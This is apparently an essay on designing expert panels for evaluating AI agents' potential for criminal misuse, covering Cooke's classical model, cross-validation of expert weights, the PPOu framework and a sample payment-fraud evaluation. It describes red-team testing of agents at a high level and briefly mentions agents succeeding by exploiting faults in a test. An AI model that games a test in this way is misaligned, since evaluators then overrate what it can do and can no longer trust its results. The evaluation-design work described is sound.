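A red team can show that an AI agent is able to commit a crime, but the organisers of a misuse evaluation still have to decide which crimes to test, which steps of each to include, what makes a task realistic and what counts as uplift. They also have to estimate how likely criminals are to use the agent. No single profession knows enough to do all of this, so the organisers will get better answers if they ask different people about each question.

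### Five decisions and eight kinds of expert

Investigators and bank fraud analysts can say which crimes are common and costly now. Victim support workers hear about offences that people are too ashamed to report. Someone who helps victims of online abuse would probably have added synthetic sexual images to the UCL workshop's list in 2019. Agent engineers can suggest crimes that are too much work for offenders now but that an agent could carry out cheaply.

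Former offenders are especially useful for dividing a crime into steps, because they know the routine ones that others overlook. In a fraud, for example, an outsider tends to think of the persuasion, but the fraudster may have spent more time arranging to receive the money. Investigators know which steps leave evidence. Each offender knows only a few methods, so a criminologist who has studied many cases should check whether an offender's account is typical.

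Building a realistic task takes both case material and technical skill. Bank analysts can describe how customers and payment controls respond. Agent engineers can give the agent suitable tools and let it retry after a mistake, since an agent that fails because it was set up poorly may look safer than it is. Security testers can notice when the agent has succeeded only by exploiting a fault in the test.

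To measure uplift, the organisers need to know what offenders can do without the agent. Former offenders and investigators know the tools and scripts already in use, and a criminologist trained in experiments can design the comparison group. Agent engineers are a poor choice to set this baseline by themselves, because they may compare the agent with a person working by hand when criminals already have cheap software.

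Former offenders and criminologists can help judge how likely real misuse is, because they can explain why people change methods or stay with old ones. Superforecasters are good at turning such reasons into probabilities. Their forecasts came closer than those of virologists to the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, though chance may explain part of the gap.

| Group | Most useful for | Likely blind spots | Interests that may bias answers |
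|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Steps that leave evidence, links between cases | Unreported crimes, offenders nobody catches | A bigger threat supports a bigger budget |
| Bank fraud analysts | Losses, payment patterns, effect of controls | Events before the payment, other banks' customers | The bank may want its losses to look small or to blame others |
| Security testers | Unexpected ways to use or defeat a system | Whether the crime pays | Dramatic findings bring in work |
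| Former offenders | Costs, trust between criminals, getting paid | Methods that appeared after they stopped | Pay and status, or hiding other offences |
| Victim support workers | Harm, unreported crimes, how victims were persuaded | Technical methods, victims who never seek help | Their charities need funding |
| Criminologists | Patterns across many offenders | Very recent changes | Loyalty to their own theories |
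| Agent engineers | What agents can do now and may do soon | Offenders' habits, difficulties of ordinary users | The employer may want its product to look safe or powerful |
| Superforecasters | Probabilities, comparison with past events | Private knowledge, crimes nobody asks them about | Protecting a good score by avoiding bold forecasts |

Investigators, security testers and charities may all benefit if a threat looks large, so mixing the groups doesn't necessarily cancel out their interests. The organisers should record each person's interests and include some people who would gain if the threat turned out to be small.

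The experts' employer matters too. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that an AI company's own staff often know best how to get the most out of its systems. But they may know little about the crime, and may play down risks if they believe the company wants to release its product. Outside contractors bring wider knowledge, but often must sign confidentiality agreements that could discourage them from speaking publicly. An independent body could choose and supervise the testers instead.

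Few people know both AI agents and crime well, which Murray and colleagues gave as a reason for trying language models as estimators. In a human panel, pairing an engineer with a fraud analyst to design each task is probably more practical than finding one person who knows both.

### Experience and self-confidence

Most organisers choose experts by job title, years of experience or reputation. Holm and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, tested whether three such signs predict calibration in cyber security, meaning how well a person's estimates match real observations. They ran four surveys on different parts of the field, with 271 people in total.

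Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. People who thought they knew more than others tended to have more experience, so the two measures can agree without either being a reliable guide to accuracy. An organiser who chooses experts for their long experience and confidence may just be selecting for seniority.

Agreement with other experts was a better sign of calibration. The average correlation between the two was 0.407, so agreement accounted for about 17% of the differences in calibration between people (0.407² ≈ 0.17). But choosing a panel this way is risky, because someone who notices a new crime before anyone else will disagree with the group, and experts who agree can all be wrong. Nearly all of Lugar's specialists were wrong in the same direction about how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

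Training may still help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions. Basic knowledge may matter a great deal, while further years in the job add little. An organiser can set a modest minimum level of knowledge and test everyone who meets it.

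### Cooke's classical model

The best-known test of this kind is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s for subjects such as nuclear safety. It uses seed questions to decide how much each expert's answers should count. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the calculation.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three numbers create four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten seed questions, about nine of the true answers should fall between a good expert's lowest and highest numbers, with roughly half of those below the middle one.

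The calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers in an interval and *p* the share expected there, the organiser calculates

D = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p)

over the four intervals. An empty interval adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would get a *D* at least this large, according to a standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). Scores near 1 indicate a good fit, and scores near 0 a bad one.

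An expert could score well on calibration with very wide ranges, so the model also rewards informativeness. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest range that contains all the experts' numbers and the true answer, and usually widens it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this range that an interval covers, the expert's informativeness is

sum of p × ln(p / r)

Suppose three experts estimate how many cases of a certain fraud a bank recorded last month. A fraud analyst answers 30, 60 and 90, a security tester 10, 25 and 40, and an agent engineer 98, 104 and 110. The true number is 70. The answers run from 10 to 110, so the widened range is 0 to 120. The analyst's numbers divide it into four equal parts, which gives a score of

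2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.25) ≈ 0.37

The tester scores 1.00 and the engineer 1.81, because their ranges are narrower. Informativeness ignores whether the answer was right. If these are also their average scores over ten questions, the full calculation might look like this:

| | Fraud analyst | Security tester | Agent engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 1 | 2 |
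| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| *D* | 0.89 | 1.50 | 10.62 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Informativeness | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| Calibration × informativeness | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| **Weight with a cut-off of 0.05** | **31%** | **69%** | **0%** |

The engineer's ranges missed the true value five times out of ten, so the engineer's calibration score falls below the cut-off and the engineer gets no weight. Without a cut-off, the engineer would still get only about 2.5% of the weight, because calibration varies far more between experts than informativeness does. The tester gets more weight than the analyst because the tester's ranges were much narrower and almost as well calibrated.

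The organisers then apply these weights to the question they care about. If the analyst, tester and engineer put the chance that criminals will adopt a certain method at 20%, 50% and 95%, the plain average is 55% and the weighted average is about 41%.

A computer tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. This can leave good experts with no weight. Cooke says that giving them no weight isn't a rejection, because a smaller group already captures what they contributed. That may be true of their numerical estimates, but not of a list of possible crimes, where a poorly calibrated expert may have named the one crime that everybody else missed.

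Ten questions are also too few to detect some faults, such as ranges that are too wide. If all ten correct answers fall inside an expert's ranges, split evenly above and below the middle values, the calibration score is still 0.55. With thirty questions and the same pattern, it would be about 0.10.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

Cooke's early evidence came from 45 studies in which performance weights usually beat equal weights. But he had tested the performance weights on the same seed questions he used to set them, which gave them an advantage. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method would perform on other questions and whether it encouraged experts to be honest about each question.

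Researchers seldom know the answers to a study's real questions, so they test the weights on seed questions they have set aside. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies. If each study were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

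Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. In their example, two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the organiser removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The organiser then tests that forecast on the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect on the weights, so each removal lowers the forecast for the result being tested.

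Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

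Performance weights performed better in these comparisons because they gave narrower ranges. In the larger collection, their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Success was measured as calibration multiplied by informativeness, so a large gain in informativeness from narrower ranges could outweigh the loss in calibration. An organiser who mainly fears underestimating a new crime may reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

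Results also vary widely around the average. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights. Colson and Cooke found no clear link between the advantage of performance weights and the number of experts. The advantage was larger when the best expert on the panel was well calibrated, so weighting can't make up for a lack of good forecasters.

Critics of the classical model say organisers can't measure expertise reliably enough to justify giving experts unequal weights. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation had ignored the public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experiments could settle the question. Their demand for experiments is reasonable, because most of the studies come from people who use the method, and a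 test on two held-out questions from a set of ten gives little information about any one study.

Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting the experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing a single best estimate from 570 predictions. Averaging the experts' middle values gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining the ranges with performance weights. So most of the improvement came from combining the ranges. Performance weights reduced the typical error by only about another 12%, and that figure appears to come from the same questions used to set the weights.

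One of their examples shows why the ranges help. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, probably because a few very high answers pulled it up, but the middle value of their combined ranges was close to 200.

Equal weights are the safer starting point for a misuse evaluation. Organisers can also calculate performance weights and use them if they do better than equal weights on held-out questions. Organisers should settle on this rule before seeing the forecasts, or they will be tempted to pick whichever answer they prefer.

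### The shortage of seed questions about crime

Seed questions must be ones that the experts can't look up, and these are easier to write about rivers or diseases than about fraud. Crime figures leave out unreported offences, an expert may already have read the published figures, and fraud committed by AI agents is too new to have a long record. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list on Cooke's website, has 47 entries on ecosystems and public health but only one on information security. That entry is probably the study that Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2012) published as *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation*.

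Private records can supply some of the questions. For example, a bank could ask how many times last year customers were warned about a suspicious payment and confirmed it as genuine. Anyone who has seen the records has to skip those questions. *Experiences from using indicators to validate expert judgments in security risk analysis* describes a related approach, in which analysts compared experts' estimates of likelihood with indicators from historical data. Organisers can also ask experts to forecast official figures due within a few months, or the results of the organisers' own early tests before anyone runs them.

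Similar seed questions provide less information about an expert than the same number of unrelated ones. If eight questions concern fraud losses in the same year, an unexpected surge will push all eight answers above the experts' estimates. An expert who failed to predict that one surge will appear to have made eight separate errors. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measured this effect in three studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil markets and growth. Their sets of 21, 18 and 20 seed questions carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 unrelated ones, although the exact figures depend on assumptions about how the questions were linked.

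In Calleo's simulations, the usual method gave up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts a score below 0.05, when only 5% should have scored that low. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number can't provide more information than about 15 unrelated questions. Organisers should therefore vary the years, types of fraud and data sources that the questions cover.

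The simulations also suggest that weighting works better without a cut-off. When the computer chose the best cut-off, the model gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. When every expert kept some weight, the typical error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

More seed questions help, but experts will answer only a limited number. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of AI models, which can answer any number of questions. The panel's accuracy on a knowledge test rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. A gain of less than two percentage points would hardly justify asking busy investigators 45 more questions.

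Offenders are even harder to reach. Büscher and Kusche note in *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism* that researchers who can't reach extremists and terrorists have to rely mainly on expert input. People who study fraud have more options, such as court files, criminal forums, and former offenders who now work with charities or probation services. But offenders who volunteer have usually stopped or been caught, so they should take the same seed test as everyone else.

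### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Even a well-chosen panel can confuse what an agent can do with what criminals will do. Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, designed the PPOu framework (plausibility, performance and observed use) to keep these questions separate. Each stage requires different evidence and experts.

At the plausibility stage, security testers and agent engineers try to get the system to carry out the misuse once. A failure is hard to interpret because a better instruction, an extra tool or a second attempt might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that testers treat a misuse as plausible if the system comes close enough that such changes could make it succeed.

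At the performance stage, researchers measure how well, reliably and cheaply the system performs the task, compared with the tools offenders already have. They might use a written test, a laboratory experiment or a model of an offender's costs. Sometimes they can run a real-world trial. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which researchers sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. Most crimes are too harmful to test on the public, so fraud researchers usually need simulations.

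Observed use means evidence that people are committing the crime with the system. Investigators, journalists and the AI companies' monitoring teams try to find out who is doing it, what they use the system for, and how often. The findings can surprise analysts, who often assume that an adversary will do what they would do themselves. According to Goldstein and Sastry, American officials in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

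The framework doesn't provide a formula for combining the stages, and organisers shouldn't just add up three scores. Suppose an agent completes one simulated fraud in 50 attempts and nobody has seen criminals use it. Organisers should test again when a better model appears. If the agent completes 30 out of 50 at a tenth of the usual cost, the developer should improve its safeguards even without a known victim, because the first cases may be hard to detect. If investigators find criminals using an agent that couldn't complete the fraud in testing, the test was probably wrong.

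The framework also starts with a crime that somebody has chosen. Goldstein and Sastry list several ways to find candidate crimes, including past incidents, existing lists of risks and expert advice, but acknowledge that the assessment can only cover crimes that people have thought of. Separate panels and private lists are therefore still necessary.

### A panel for one evaluation: payment fraud by an agent

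Suppose a government testing body wants to know whether an AI agent could carry out every step of a payment fraud, from choosing a victim to receiving the money. It begins in January 2027 and wants forecasts it can score two years later. The following design would suit that task.

The body recruits 32 people. A fraud panel has four investigators, four bank fraud analysts and four victim support workers. An attack panel has four former offenders, four security testers and four agent engineers. Four criminologists and four superforecasters join later for the forecasts. If people accept as rarely as they did for SaferAI's ransomware study, where nine of the 43 people invited took part, the body will have to invite about 150.

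All panel members receive the same rate of pay whatever they conclude, and their interests are published without their names. A charity recruits the former offenders, who between them have committed at least two kinds of fraud and include people active in the past three years. Nobody asks them about crimes for which they haven't been prosecuted. No more than two panel members work for the same organisation, and nobody from the agent's developer has a vote.

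All 32 people take a test of 20 seed questions, giving 5%, 50% and 95% values for each. Five questions come from bank records, five from closed cases, five from official figures due within three months, and five from small tests of the agent that the body hasn't yet run. Mixing the sources makes it less likely that one surprise will spoil many answers. The organisers also check the performance weights by setting them on 16 questions and testing them on the other four. A computer can repeat this for all 4,845 possible splits.

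Before any briefing, each member of the two panels privately lists ways an agent might carry out or assist a payment fraud, and the steps where it would help most. The organisers merge only items that are clearly the same, and record how many people proposed each one. Each person then rates the items on their own panel's list by dividing 100 points among them, so they can't rate every item highly. The panels don't see each other's lists until they have finished rating, because two groups can expect quite different crimes, as Coutorie's police and hackers did in 1995.

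The panels then exchange ratings and written reasons, and everyone rates the combined list again in private. The organisers keep both sets of ratings.

**Protection of minority ideas.** Suppose the combined list has 40 methods and the body can afford to test 12. It chooses them as follows:

- six with the highest average rating across the two panels
- four that one panel rates highly and the other does not, two from each panel
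- two drawn at random from the remaining 30

Drawing some low-ranked ideas at random gives ideas that only one person understood a chance of being tested, and it also helps check the ranking. If the body repeats the exercise and none of 16 randomly drawn ideas works, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 17% of the low-ranked ideas would have worked. If several do work, the panels' ratings are a poor way to choose which ideas to test.

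The test runs in a closed simulation with invented customers and a mock bank. Victim support workers check that the simulated customers react believably, and bank analysts check that the bank's controls do too. Agent engineers set up the agent, and security testers look for results that depend on faults in the simulation. Only a small team sees the full tasks and transcripts.

The body compares 60 people who have the agent with 60 who have only ordinary tools, and also runs the agent by itself. It defines success in advance as completing the whole sequence. It also records the hours of human work, because the time saved could matter more than the success rate. If 30% succeed with the agent and 10% without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

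**Dated forecasts.** The criminologists and superforecasters now join the others. After seeing the test results, all 32 people forecast real use, first alone and then again after reading one another's reasons. The questions include:

- By 31 December 2028, will a British court, police force or bank publish evidence of a payment fraud in which an AI agent did all the work from first contact to receiving the money?
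- In a random sample of 500 payment frauds from 2028, in how many will reviewers find that an agent conducted most of the conversation with the victim?
- How would the answers change if the developer introduced a named safeguard by the end of 2027?

Experts answer the first question with a probability and the second with 5%, 50% and 95% values. For the third, only the forecasts that match what the developer does will count. Before anyone answers, reviewers apply the same written rules to 500 cases from 2026 to provide a baseline.

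If agents conduct 2% of the frauds, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain some of those cases. If they conduct 0.1%, the sample will contain none about 61% of the time. Reviewers will also miss cases where the messages are gone or look as if a person wrote them, so the body asks AI companies how many accounts they have closed for this kind of fraud and reports that number separately.

In the spring of 2029, three judges who were not on the panel decide the answers to the forecast questions. The organisers calculate Brier scores for the probabilities and check how often the forecast ranges contained the true values. They compare the panel's results with those of the superforecasters alone, with equally weighted and performance-weighted combinations of the forecasts, and with a simple forecast that the 2028 sample will look like the one from 2026. They publish the scores even if the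 simple forecast scores best.

The judges also go back to the original lists and count hits, misses and false alarms for each group. A handful of forecasts can't show that investigators are better forecasters than engineers, so the body doesn't drop a group after one poor result. It looks for threats that only one group named. If the 2028 sample contains five new methods, and two of them were on only the victim support workers' list, those workers should keep their places on the next panel, even if their probabilities were the least accurate.
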